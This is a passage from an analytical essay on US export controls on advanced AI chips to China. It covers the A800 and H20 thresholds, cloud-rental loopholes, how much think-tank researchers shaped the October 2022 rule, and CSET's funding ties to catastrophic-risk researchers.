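The A100's links to other GPUs carried 600 gigabytes a second, exactly the limit for connection speed. The chip met the other condition too, so Nvidia needed a licence to sell it in China.

Nvidia then made the A800 for Chinese customers. It had the same processing speed as the A100 and the same score of 4,992, but Nvidia cut the speed of its links to 400 gigabytes a second, according to the Congressional Research Service. The new threshold covered only chips that met both conditions, so the A800 needed no licence under it.

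The 600-gigabyte condition exempted chips for individual machines, which don't need such fast links. But slower links only made a cluster less efficient, and developers could partly compensate by arranging the work so that the chips exchanged less data. BIS wrote in 2023 that it had learned of chips outside the controls that could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

### Performance density

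In October 2023 BIS removed the transfer rate from the definition, according to JD Supra's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls*. It kept the limit of 4,800 and renamed the processing score "total processing performance". The calculation became more precise, but the A100 still scored 4,992. Removing the transfer rate was enough by itself to bring the A800 under control.

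BIS also added a second measure, performance density, which is the processing score divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Only the parts that do calculations count, and only if the manufacturer used non-planar transistors, the feature that Khan had suggested as a marker. The A100 and A800 have an area of 826 square millimetres:

4,992 ÷ 826 ≈ 6.04

The new rule restricted data-centre chips with a density of at least 5.92 and a score of at least 1,600. BIS wanted to prevent buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. If Nvidia divided the A100 into three equal chips, each would score 1,664, far below the old limit of 4,800, but together they could do as many calculations as the original. The new rule would restrict all three because their density would still be 6.04, as each would have a third of the A100's area and a third of its performance. If Nvidia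 divided it into four, each chip would score 1,248, too low for the rule to apply, though the buyer would have to connect more chips.

BIS also created a lower tier for less dense data-centre chips that a well-funded developer could still use to train large systems. It covered chips that scored from 2,400 to just under 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6, and chips that scored at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. A seller could ship these to China without a licence if it notified BIS and the agency did not object within 25 days.

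Buchanan later said that the controls should have used density from the start. That would have closed the loophole for smaller chips, but it would not have stopped the A800 if BIS had kept the transfer-rate condition. BIS's mistake was to restrict only chips that met both the transfer-rate condition and the performance threshold. It could have avoided this in 2022, without a new measure, by restricting every data-centre chip that scored 4,800 or more. The correction took about a year, during which Chinese companies could legally buy A800s and the more powerful H800s, including those that DeepSeek used.

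Nvidia responded to the new limits with the H20, a version of its H100 with much of the processing capacity switched off. The H20's published speed of 148 trillion operations a second at 16 bits gives it a score of 2,368.

| Nvidia chip | Processing score | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Density | Above October 2022 threshold? | Above October 2023 threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.04 | Yes | Yes |
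| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.04 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

The H20 was only just outside the lower tier, which began at a score of 2,400 or, for chips that scored less, a density of 3.2. Like the A800, it was built to fit the rule, but Chinese buyers lost much more performance under the second set of limits than under the first. The A800 kept all of the A100's processing speed, while the H20 had about 15 per cent of the H100's.

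The thresholds still measured only part of what makes a chip useful. The H20 kept very fast memory, which matters greatly for inference because the chip repeatedly reads the model's parameters as it produces an answer. The Trump administration temporarily halted H20 exports in 2025, which shows that officials may have to act on individual chips even when a technical threshold exists.

When BIS removed the transfer rate, it also lost its means of distinguishing gaming chips from server chips, so it exempted chips that scored below 4,800 and that the manufacturer had not designed or marketed for data centres. More powerful gaming chips could go to China under the 25-day notification procedure. The definition had been based on physical features, but it now depended partly on a chip's intended market, which is close to its intended use.

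### Renting the chips instead

None of these thresholds would stop the cloud company in Chengdu from renting A100s in a foreign data centre. Its engineers would send data over the internet and get back a trained model. The chips would not move, so they would not be exported.

Khan had proposed vetting large cloud purchases to close this gap. In his example, a Chinese organisation sets up a shell company in the United States and rents computing power from an American provider. The organisation could also hide its location by connecting through another computer. Khan admitted he didn't know which law would best support the vetting.

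CNAS's *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* (2023) confirmed that the controls still did not cover cloud services and predicted that Chinese companies might rent more computing power from abroad as the chips available at home fell behind. A month later, CNAS's *Chinese Firms Are Evading Chip Controls* (2023) cited reports that blacklisted organisations, including China's main nuclear weapons laboratory, had obtained restricted chips, or access to them, through smuggling and cloud rental. Neither the Entity List nor the controls on the chips themselves had been enough to keep the laboratory from using restricted chips.

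In the 2023 revision, BIS partly addressed the problem by requiring licences for advanced chips going to Chinese-headquartered companies in other countries. A Chinese company could no longer freely equip its own data centre abroad, but it could still rent computing power in someone else's. BIS asked cloud providers and others to comment on possible rules for checking customers. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a broader rule meant partly to limit Chinese access through foreign data centres, but the Trump administration withdrew it. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* reported that ByteDance and Alibaba were still training language models on advanced American chips in third countries.

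Item controls do little to restrict cloud access because the chip stays where it is and only the user changes. Cloud controls therefore have to apply to users, with the same risk that a military customer will hide behind a civilian one. They have some advantages over controls on chip sales. A provider can cut off a customer at any time and see how much computing power it uses. Large training runs are also harder to conceal than an order for a few dozen chips because they occupy thousands of GPUs for weeks, though a customer could divide the work among several providers.

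The November 2026 licence requirement covers data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, whether or not those companies work with the army. If the Chengdu company rented enough computing power to exceed the limit, the data centre would need a licence to get advanced chips, even if all the company's customers were hospitals. But if the company rented through a shell company in Singapore, somebody would first have to find out that the tenant was Chinese.

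## How far the research shaped the October 2022 rule

By October 2022, several of the people who had proposed denying China chipmaking machines were working in the White House. It is tempting to conclude that their research produced the rule. But a policy brief can shape a regulation in different ways, and each calls for different evidence:

- Officials may adopt what the brief proposes. Comparing the proposals with the rule tests this.
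- The authors may join the government and write the policy themselves, even if they depart from their own proposals. The evidence for this is in their careers and in accounts of the decision.
- Officials may act only because of the research. Testing this means asking what they would have done without it, given everything else that was pushing them towards controls.

### What the commission recommended

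CSET published its proposals in Khan's January 2021 brief. Two months later, the congressional commission on AI (NSCAI) published its own in *Blueprint for Action* (2021). The commission wanted the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to adopt a presumption of denial for lithography machines that could make chips at 16 nm and below, which meant EUV and immersion machines, and to withhold specialised parts for those machines. Controls on other tools could follow, depending on whether the Dutch and Japanese agreed and how well existing controls were working.

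For AI chips, the commission proposed much milder rules. Sellers would certify that Chinese buyers would not use high-end chips for human rights abuses such as mass surveillance. Every quarter, they would tell the Commerce Department which companies had bought the chips and how many. The commission thought "sweeping controls on general-use semiconductors" would probably substantially damage the American chip industry. Its draft executive order said that technology controls were meant to slow competitors, "not stop them in their tracks".

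Much of the commission's equipment policy came from CSET. The commission's notes cite Khan's brief on both lithography and atomic layer etching, which removes material from a chip one layer of atoms at a time. Khan had suggested that the United States control those etching tools with Japan and the United Kingdom, and the commission named the same two partners. The commission's list of parts for EUV machines (light sources, mirrors and laser amplifiers) has the same items in the same order as Khan's.

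This is the best-documented case of CSET's influence, but it shows CSET influencing another group of advisers, not the government. Because CSET influenced the commission, their agreement on a policy is weaker support for it than if each had done its own analysis.

### The rule's equipment provisions

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted chipmaking in China in four ways, one of which was to add certain tools to the control list for China. Three weeks after the announcement, Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez said there were about 11 of these tools and that only American companies made them (CNAS transcript, *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez*, 2022).

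BIS also required a licence for anything under US export rules, however ordinary, if the exporter knew that it would help to develop or make chips at an advanced fab in China. CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* gives the limits that made a fab advanced:

- logic chips, which do calculations, at 16 or 14 nm and below
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 18 nm and below
- NAND flash, which stores data when the power is off, with 128 or more layers of memory cells

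Under this control, whether a tool needed a licence depended on the chips the fab made. An American cleaning tool needed one if it was going to a fab that made 14 nm processors, but not if the fab made 28 nm chips. For some goods, an exporter also needed a licence if it couldn't find out what the fab was able to make.

One of the other two measures required exporters to get a licence to supply items for making chipmaking equipment in China. Estevez said this would stop Chinese companies from replicating the tools they could no longer buy. The other required Americans to get a licence to help an advanced Chinese fab, even if the goods involved were foreign and outside US export rules. Estevez said he was going after people who made decisions or worked on production lines, not "the billing clerk". CSIS reported that at least 43 senior executives at Chinese chip companies were US citizens and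 might have to choose between their jobs and their citizenship.

The rule quickly caused leading toolmakers to stop servicing equipment at Chinese fabs, where many machines need maintenance every couple of days, according to *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet* (Sheehan, 2022).

The rule was more lenient towards fabs in China that belonged to American or allied companies. Officials would review their licence applications case by case, considering the level of technology, the customers and the company's compliance plans. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix soon obtained one-year licences to keep operating in China.

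The rule did little about lithography, which both Khan and the commission had put first. EUV and immersion machines come from the Netherlands and Japan, and BIS did not extend the foreign direct product rule to foreign chipmaking equipment. The restriction on American staff did reach ASML, which told its US employees to stop serving Chinese customers while it studied the rule. But exports of the machines themselves were still up to the Dutch and Japanese governments. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) describes the result, estimating that China's several hundred deep ultraviolet machines will almost certainly be able to print millions of high-end logic chips in 2026.

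### The proposals and the rule compared

| Issue | Khan, January 2021 | NSCAI's chip recommendations, March 2021 | October 2022 rule | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment for advanced fabs | Restrict at 28 or 16 nm and below, lithography first | Restrict lithography for 16 nm and below | Restricts American tools and supplies for fabs at 16/14 nm and below | Threshold yes, lithography no |
| Licences for Chinese fabs | Presumption of denial, with possible exemptions for allied-owned fabs | Presumption of denial for lithography | Presumption of denial, with case-by-case review for American- and allied-owned fabs | Yes |
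| Foreign direct product rule | Use sparingly, if allies won't cooperate | None | Covers AI chips and supercomputers throughout China | In part |
| Supercomputers | Refuse chips to supercomputing centres | None | Restricts items for any large supercomputer in China | Yes, with Khan |
| Civilian sales of AI chips | Allow | Allow, with certificates and reports | Presumption of denial for the most capable chips | No |
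| Allies | Act together with all producing countries | Act with the Netherlands and Japan | United States acted alone while talks continued | No |
| Cloud computing | Vet large purchases and require licences for some | None | Not covered | No |

Some of the matches are weak evidence of influence, because officials could easily have made the same choices without reading either report. China's best chipmaker had reached 14 nm, so anyone trying to stop its progress might have drawn the line there. BIS had long used a presumption of denial for companies on the Entity List.

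Whether to apply a presumption of denial more widely was still under debate. Khan had argued that case-by-case review achieved little because officials usually approved applications. Estevez disputed a claim that BIS approved 95 per cent of licences for China, putting the figure closer to 67 per cent. He said that numbers above 90 per cent excluded applications BIS had sent back with questions. Even by his figure, most applications succeeded, so a presumption of denial was a real change.

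The more distinctive matches are in the details. Khan had suggested exempting American-owned and allied-owned fabs in China that obeyed the controls, and BIS gave such fabs a separate licensing policy. He had also advised restricting a product only if every country that made it took part. A ban on tools that only American companies make meets that condition even when the United States acts alone, but the wider ban on supplying advanced fabs did not meet it because it covered ordinary goods that foreign companies also sold.

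The limits on parts for Chinese toolmakers, which Sheehan called novel, were new as regulation, but Khan and the commission had both proposed withholding parts for lithography machines. BIS extended the idea to chipmaking equipment more generally. The limits for memory chips had no counterpart in Khan's comparison of thresholds or in the commission's recommendation.

The rule differed most from the research in its treatment of chips. Both reports wanted civilian sales to continue, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped them for the most capable AI chips. BIS also expected this part of the rule to affect the most transactions. It estimated that the new controls would bring about 1,700 extra licence applications a year, with 1,600 due to the controls on chips and computers, 50 to the new equipment listings and 25 to the restrictions on supplying advanced fabs and toolmakers.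 Applications are an imperfect measure of the rule's effect, because companies often don't apply when they expect a refusal.

Khan and Flynn had advised against a chip ban only until controls on chipmaking machines had limited China's capacity. BIS announced the ban and the machine controls on the same day, before the Dutch and Japanese had agreed to withhold the most important machines.

Sheehan explained that as long as Chinese designers could use TSMC and Chinese fabs could buy American tools, they had little reason to work together and learn from one another. The government was giving up this advantage, because a ban would force them to cooperate. It was betting that losing foreign parts and expertise would hurt Chinese companies more than the new cooperation would help them.

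Estevez later said that officials had considered keeping China dependent and rejected the idea. He told The Wire China in 2026 that Chinese companies would use American technology only until they could replace it, and he called the case for dependence "a specious argument". He was answering the chip industry's version of that argument. His objection has less force against Khan's version, which, unlike the industry's, included a ban on chipmaking machines to prevent that replacement.

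On allies, the rule departed from the research mainly in its timing, because the United States acted before reaching an agreement with them. Khan, the commission and the administration all wanted the Netherlands and Japan to take part, and the administration promised in the rule to replace the American controls on chips and equipment if an international export control group adopted its own. But CSIS reported that talks earlier in 2022 had been inconclusive. Acting without an agreement also failed a test in the commission's draft executive order, which required coordination with allies that could make the same technology.

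Estevez said the allies kept asking the United States to show it had "skin in the game". Khan had used the same phrase in 2021 about controls on American tools. The phrase is too common to prove that anyone borrowed it, and Estevez attributed the demand to the allies.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also departed from the commission's advice on procedure. The commission wanted outside experts to comment on new technology controls before they took effect. BIS cited urgency and invited public comments only afterwards. The equipment restrictions took effect on the day of the announcement, according to BIS, and the chip controls two weeks later.

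The rule omitted cloud computing even though Khan had described this gap in detail and was now in government, so a lack of warning doesn't explain the omission. Officials may have lacked the legal authority to close the gap, which Khan had been unsure they had, or they may have decided to leave a difficult problem for later.

### From research posts to the White House

The accounts of how the researchers joined the government come mainly from The Wire China, which interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials for a September 2025 article. Jason Matheny ran CSET when Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Khan wrote reports there favouring controls. Chris McGuire led research at the commission. By 2021 all five had joined the Biden administration. They and other former CSET staff worked in the White House science office and the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defence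 policy for the president.

Some of them had a larger part in the rule than others. Several former officials described Chhabra as a key architect who got the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments to cooperate. A former Commerce official said that Chhabra "knew exactly what he was doing the day he got in" and that the group had stretched existing law as far as it would go. The Wire China credits Khan with helping to design the controls. Buchanan, who later became a special adviser on AI, told ChinaTalk that the small group that began the process in 2021 included himself, Chhabra, Khan, McGuire and Teddy Collins.

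These careers are strong evidence that the researchers carried their ideas into government, but they don't show that the ideas were new to the people who hired them. According to The Wire China, the group was told to start work on equipment controls as early as the transition between Biden's election and inauguration. Somebody senior therefore wanted such controls from the start. That person may have learned of them from CSET's work, or may have chosen CSET's researchers because they already supported a policy the new administration wanted.

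### How a plan for machines became a ban on chips

The plan began with chipmaking equipment, as Khan and the commission had recommended. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, backed it. The group then extended the plan to AI chips, using the foreign direct product rule to stop factories in other countries from supplying China. The Wire China calls this a "critical extension" but doesn't explain why the officials, including Khan, gave up on allowing chip sales to civilian buyers.

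By December 2021, planning for the China controls was far enough along for Sullivan to consider using the same approach against Russia, whose troops were massing on the border with Ukraine. Two people told The Wire China that he asked at a Christmas party why the United States wouldn't do to Russia what it was planning to do to China. The United States used the foreign direct product rule against Russia immediately after the invasion in February 2022. The measure against China was announced later but seems to have been planned first.

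Biden had approved the controls by early 2022. Former officials remember him telling his staff to keep them narrow and "use a scalpel". Four people recalled a different instruction, to "go for the jugular", on competition with China more generally.

CSET's *Silicon Twist*, which showed how easily the Chinese army bought American AI chips, was published in June 2022, months after Biden approved the chip ban, so the published study can't have prompted it. Officials could have seen the findings earlier, and the study may have helped them defend the decision. The findings seem to give a reason to oppose sales to civilian buyers, and Sheehan wrote that revelations of this kind had strengthened the case for a wider ban.

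Months of work followed, and Buchanan told ChinaTalk that getting departments to agree was a slog. He recalled making a point in a meeting and being told that "Professor Buchanan" had worked out the theory, but this was practice. He said the theory had been settled in 2019 and 2020, and the hard part was getting the government to act on it. He accepted there were good reasons for delay, since the policy would cut a huge country off from an important technology and cost one of America's most valuable companies some of its sales.

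Buchanan, who called his own view "maximalist", did not get everything he wanted. He said that, in hindsight, a more aggressive option would have been to apply the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment as well, instead of negotiating with the Dutch and Japanese. He would also have restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use, much earlier. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* introduced both measures in part. The Wire China reported that the new equipment rule exempted Japan and the Netherlands.

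Much of this account comes from people who took part in the events. Buchanan and McGuire both have reason to remember their early views as important, and McGuire was still arguing for tighter equipment controls in his 2025 testimony to Congress. The Wire China interviewed many officials, which is some protection against this, though many of them spoke anonymously. Estevez, who came from the Defense Department and signed off on controls at Commerce, gave the same publication a different explanation. He attributed the rule to the military principle that American forces should always have better equipment than their opponents, and to the Trump administration's earlier actions.

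### Huawei, SMIC and ASML

American policy began to change before CSET existed. The Congressional Research Service found that until 2018, US controls let companies throughout the chip supply chain sell a range of products and services in China. The Trump administration then took three steps that the Biden administration built on.

The Trump administration put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, which did less damage than officials expected. Gregory Allen of CSIS told The Wire China that companies kept supplying Huawei, arguing that goods not shipped from the United States weren't US exports. Huawei could still get advanced chips from factories in Taiwan and South Korea. In 2020 the administration closed much of that gap with a version of the foreign direct product rule written for Huawei.

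The next risk was that Huawei would turn to Chinese factories. The administration restricted SMIC, first as a company that supported the Chinese military and then through the Entity List.

It also pressed the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling EUV machines to China. Sheehan dates the successful lobbying to 2018, while van Gerven, in *US report recommends sinking more ASML exports to China*, dates the Dutch refusal to 2019. According to the commission's notes, the sales contract expired before ASML delivered the machine. Whichever date is right, officials had identified EUV as a chokepoint before Khan published his first paper on the subject.

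Estevez credited this work to Matt Pottinger, Trump's deputy national security adviser, and the people around him. He saw "a continuity of action" between the two administrations. Ball (2025), a former Trump official, told Congress that Trump had identified chipmaking equipment as a problem in 2019.

The supercomputer provisions have an even longer history. BIS had listed four Chinese supercomputing organisations in February 2015 because it believed their machines were used in nuclear weapons work. One of them, the National University of Defense Technology, had built two of the machines with American processors. BIS listed five more organisations in 2019 and seven in April 2021. The October 2022 rule extended these restrictions from named organisations to any computer in China that could do 100 quadrillion high-precision calculations a second in a space of about 1,180 cubic metres. BIS had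 already been refusing chips to supercomputing centres for years when Khan recommended it, so the policy did not originate with him.

All this supports the view that the rule grew mainly out of earlier controls, with little influence from the researchers. Officials restricted a company, found a gap in the restrictions, closed it and then found another. They extended controls from American goods to goods made abroad, and from chips to the machines that make them. Sheehan similarly described the policy before October 2022 as more than four years of experiment and revision.

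But closing gaps in the Huawei controls would not by itself have led to a ban on AI chips. The Huawei restrictions were about a telecoms company and its 5G equipment, and the supercomputer listings were about weapons laboratories. In October 2022 BIS instead restricted chips based on how well they could do the calculations AI needs, whoever the buyer was. That made sense only to someone who believed computing power would largely determine who led in AI.

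According to NSCAI, by March 2021 Commerce had not identified any technologies under a 2018 law requiring restrictions on emerging technologies, and a committee of outside experts meant to advise on the subject had not met between June 2018 and May 2020. This record seems to contradict Nazak Nikakhtar, who oversaw export controls at Commerce under Trump and told GZERO (2024) that AI had been a focus of the controls since Congress passed the law.

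Speaking to The Wire China, McGuire credited the researchers with realising that the United States had a chokepoint in the chip supply chain, and the Trump administration with showing that "we had the regulatory tools to cut the Chinese off".

### Commerce, the H100 and Taiwan

The Commerce Department would have written any new controls, with or without the researchers. If its officials were reluctant, pressure from the White House mattered more.

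Most signs of reluctance at Commerce concern years other than 2022. NSCAI's *Technology Protection* said that Commerce and two other departments lacked the technical staff to design good controls, which is a different problem from reluctance. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) complained of a "fossilized licensing bureaucracy" at Commerce. The clearest evidence of disagreement comes from the 2023 revision of the rule. According to one person who spoke to The Wire China, Commerce proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip roughly equivalent to the A800, and the White House and three other departments overruled it. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said in December 2024 that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand".

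The 2023 dispute suggests that a rule left to Commerce would have been weaker on chips, the part where the White House had gone furthest beyond the earlier measures. The evidence does not prove that Commerce resisted the original rule. Estevez said in October 2022 that he had support from above to act on national security whatever the effect on trade.

Two events in 2022 affected the rule's timing. Nvidia was preparing for full production of its powerful new H100 chip, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. Then on 2 August Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, the home of TSMC. In response, China sent almost 200 military aircraft into Taiwan's air defence zone in a week and fired missiles into the surrounding waters.

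A former official told The Wire China that Beijing's reaction had created an "enabling environment" for the controls and made them more urgent, though they were not a direct response to it. Later that month, the administration privately told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the A100 and H100 to China. Biden had approved the policy months before, so neither event can explain that decision, but they may explain why the government stopped waiting for the allies. At the end of January 2023, less than four months after the rule, the Dutch and Japanese agreed to follow.

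### How outside bodies compared

Allen told The Wire China that CSET and the commission were "the two most influential" non-government institutions working on possible policies and their likely effects. Although Congress created the commission, it was outside the departments that make export policy. Allen's opinion deserves weight because he knows the field well and because he credited other institutions when his own, CSIS, might have wanted some of the credit.

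In this judgement, Allen was comparing outside institutions only with one another, not with Pottinger or Sullivan. An institution can influence how officials consider a policy more than any other think tank does without being the reason they adopt it. Allen also treated CSET and the commission as separate sources of ideas, although the commission had taken much of its equipment policy from Khan.

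CNAS's contribution before the rule is harder to see. Estevez said that before taking the job at BIS, he phoned Martijn Rasser, who ran CNAS's technology programme, because Rasser had written an article calling the bureau the most important agency nobody had heard of. The call shows that a CNAS researcher had access to the official who would issue the rule, but the article was about the agency, not about which chips to restrict. After the announcement, CNAS gave Estevez an early opportunity to explain the thresholds and answer criticism in public.

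CSIS mainly helped outsiders understand how the parts of a long and technical rule fitted together. In a paper published after the rule, Allen argued that BIS was trying to deny China four things at once: AI chips, the software to design them, the equipment to make them, and the means to build that equipment. Sheehan referred his readers to CSIS for the details. Allen's paper came too late to affect the rule's contents, though it may have influenced the later revisions.

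### Would the rule have come anyway?

The research influenced some parts of the rule more than others. BIS would probably have introduced the supercomputer provisions without CSET or the commission. It had been restricting Chinese supercomputing organisations since 2015 and had found that many of the parts they used were made outside the United States, where ordinary export controls didn't reach.

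New controls on chipmaking equipment were also likely even without the research. The Trump administration had already restricted SMIC and stopped the sale of EUV machines, and both parties in Congress favoured a tough line on China. But officials might have gone on listing one Chinese fab at a time. CSET's detailed work on which tools mattered, who made them and which nodes they were used for made it easier to write a control that covered the whole country. The research probably made this part of the rule broader and better aimed, except on lithography, where its main recommendation had to wait for the allies.

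The ban on AI chips is the part of the rule least likely to have happened in October 2022 without these people. In 2021 the White House was occupied with the pandemic and Afghanistan, and few senior officials were thinking about AI. ChatGPT, which made politicians generally interested in AI, came out in November 2022, less than two months after the rule. Buchanan and his colleagues had become convinced two years earlier that computing power was important, and they had Sullivan's support.

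If CSET had not existed, Sullivan would have had few other people with the same views to hire. The commission had found that the departments in charge of export controls were short of people who understood the technology, and Buchanan remembers a small group that had to persuade everyone else.

Events after Trump returned to office in 2025 also suggest that expert staff had influenced policy. His administration closed the part of the National Security Council that had led the work on the controls, and many specialists left the Commerce Department. That same year, the administration began to approve chip sales to China that its predecessor would probably have refused. Several officials told The Wire China that the loss of expertise had left policy to the president's wishes. The comparison is inconclusive, though, because the president had also changed, and Trump was more willing to bargain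 over export controls.

If the ban had not come in 2022, ChatGPT's success would probably have led to a similar one a year or two later. That delay would have mattered a great deal, because Chinese companies could have bought large numbers of H100s without a licence in the meantime. The researchers' main effect on chip controls was therefore to bring the ban forward.

The researchers influenced the rule by working in government and believing in the importance of computing power, not through their published advice, which was to keep selling chips to civilian buyers. This conclusion could be wrong if records from the 2020 transition show that Sullivan or another senior figure asked for a ban on AI chips before the researchers arrived.

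## How separate the security researchers and the catastrophic-risk researchers were

Former CSET staff in the White House helped bring the chip ban forward, and CSET began with money from a foundation that worried about AI causing a catastrophe. People who feared losing control of AI may therefore have helped shape a policy that officials presented as a matter of weapons and competition with China. But the security researchers and the catastrophic-risk researchers may have shared little besides a funder. The evidence for how separate they were comes from who paid for the research, where the researchers had worked before, whose ideas they cited and what reasons they gave.

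### Who paid for CSET

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $55 million over five years to start CSET. Most of the foundation's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Its grant page, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, lists the grant under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". Luke Muehlhauser, who handled the grant, announced it in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* (2019). He had previously led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first organisations to work on preventing a disaster caused by AI.

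The same Open Philanthropy programme recommended another $8 million in January 2021, the month Khan published his brief on supply chains, and added $38.92 million over three years that August. Together with the earlier grant, these come to about $102 million. CSET described the foundation as its main funder and put its total funds at more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025.

Other donors gave far less. The Hewlett Foundation awarded $2 million in November 2019 for CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity (Hewlett Foundation, *Georgetown University*). Buchanan, who wrote the triad paper, directed that project, so at least one of his backers had no particular interest in AI catastrophes.

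Open Philanthropy expected governments to make more decisions about AI if progress continued. It thought the benefits and risks would depend on details that nobody could yet foresee, so good advice to officials seemed valuable whatever happened. It also agreed with *Technology Roulette*, a CNAS report by Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy. Danzig argued that security officials often concentrate on having better technology than their rivals, which doesn't protect anyone from accidents or from what he called emergent effects, dangers that come from the behaviour of a whole system rather than from any one part. His example was how new military technology contributed to the First World War.

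The foundation feared that AI could lead to arms races and to first strikes by countries afraid of losing their weapons if they waited. It wrote that "the single-minded pursuit of technological superiority could make such risks much worse". But in a September 2022 speech, Jake Sullivan called for as large a lead as possible in certain technologies, and former CSET researchers were helping him pursue it.

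The grant page also suggests that the foundation did not plan the controls. Open Philanthropy mentioned computing among the subjects CSET would cover, but not export controls. It listed premature regulation caused by CSET as a risk of the grant, because it thought heavy government involvement in AI could do harm at that stage.

The foundation had warned that it would have to reconsider its support for CSET if Jason Matheny, the center's first director, left. Matheny joined the Biden administration in 2021, but the foundation still made its second-largest grant to CSET that August. The grant suggests that the foundation liked CSET's work in general. It is weak evidence that the foundation approved of chip controls in particular, because most of the more than 120 reports CSET had produced by then were on other subjects.

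### Where the researchers had worked before

The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, which closed in 2024, studied threats to human survival. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began as part of it. Both had close links with effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them decided that preventing an AI catastrophe should come first.

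Matheny had a background in both security and catastrophic-risk research. Before CSET he had directed IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, and he was a member of the congressional commission on AI. His official CSET biography, *Jason Matheny*, lists Oxford University among his earlier employers but doesn't name a department. His own writing is clearer evidence of his interest in catastrophic risk. In *Reducing the risk of human extinction*, Matheny (2007) argued that preventing extinction could be worth a great deal even if the danger was very unlikely, because it would save the value of all future human lives. He worked through the cost of stopping asteroids as an example. He published this argument, one of the basic ones in catastrophic-risk research, 12 years before he founded CSET.

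Open Philanthropy called him "unusually attentive to risks from emerging technologies" and thought he broadly shared its interest in cost-effective ways of doing good. In October 2019 he gave a public lecture on CSET's approach to AI and American security for the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER).

Helen Toner, CSET's first director of strategy, had even closer ties. She had been a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, then spent nine months in Beijing studying Chinese AI as a research affiliate of GovAI. She had also written about how effective altruists should understand their movement (Toner, 2014, *Effective Altruism is a Question (not an ideology)*). She is now CSET's executive director (Georgetown University, *Helen Toner*).

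In July 2019 Toner described the new centre, CSET, on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice to effective altruists (Wiblin and Harris, 2019, *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC*). The host, Robert Wiblin, disclosed that CSET's biggest donor also supported 80,000 Hours. Toner told listeners which jobs CSET wanted to fill, so it was recruiting from the effective altruism movement within months of opening.

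The interview also contains evidence that the two groups were separate. Toner said that CSET chose many of its subjects by listening to policymakers, who mostly wanted to know about competition between the United States and China. She described GovAI's work as more global and concerned with somewhat bigger questions. A few weeks before the interview, she had testified to a congressional commission on China that AI was too general and too openly shared for the United States to keep within its borders. She thought restrictions on research would mainly drive good researchers abroad. This view is compatible with controls on chips, which are physical goods, but it is odd for someone who was supposedly preparing the way for a policy of denying China technology.

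The most direct link to the chip proposals is Carrick Flynn, who wrote the 2020 paper with Khan on keeping China dependent. Brookings' *Carrick Flynn* lists him as both a research fellow at CSET and a research affiliate of GovAI, where he had been the founding assistant director. Future of Humanity Institute's *Carrick Flynn* (2022) also lists him as an affiliate of the institute while he worked at CSET. He had also written careers advice for effective altruists who wanted to work on AI policy. Flynn was therefore an established member of the catastrophic-risk field. Khan thanked him again in the January 2021 brief.

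The groups had also written together. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report on how criminals, terrorists and states might misuse AI, had 26 authors, including Toner, Flynn, the Oxford researchers Allan Dafoe and Ben Garfinkel, and Gregory Allen, who later analysed the October 2022 rule for CSIS. Toner recalled that the contributors had wanted a report that everyone in the world could support, with obvious villains. By 2019 she thought this would be much harder, because China's surveillance of Muslims in Xinjiang had made it difficult to leave governments out.

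Khan joined the next large collaboration, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, published in April 2020. Its 59 authors also included Flynn, Toner, Dafoe and Martijn Rasser of CNAS. The report proposed ways for outsiders to check AI developers' claims about safety, such as measuring precisely how much computing power a project had used. With so many authors, some may have contributed only a few comments, but these five plainly knew one another's work.

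The ties are harder to find among the officials who pushed the rule through. Open Philanthropy's short biography of Buchanan mentions his research on cybersecurity and statecraft, but no earlier connection with the foundation, Oxford's risk researchers or effective altruism. Published career accounts of Tarun Chhabra, Chris McGuire and Alan Estevez describe national security posts. Official biographies leave things out, so this doesn't prove that the officials had no such contacts.

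After leaving government, Buchanan advised Anthropic and Chhabra went to work there. Several of the company's founders had long worried about AI risk, but these later jobs are poor evidence of what either man believed in 2021.

Matheny and Khan went into the White House, but Toner and Flynn, who had the clearest connections to catastrophic-risk research, did not. Buchanan recalled Matheny asking there how many other opportunities like the chip controls they might find, and said the administration eventually did something similar with biological equipment. An official worried about catastrophes might well ask that question, since engineered diseases are another main concern of catastrophic-risk research, but so might any official who had just found a policy that seemed to work.

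### What Khan cited

Khan's brief of January 2021 has 170 endnotes, most of which cite market data, news reports and government documents. Only three cite work by Dafoe and his Oxford colleagues, but Khan used that work for parts of his theory.

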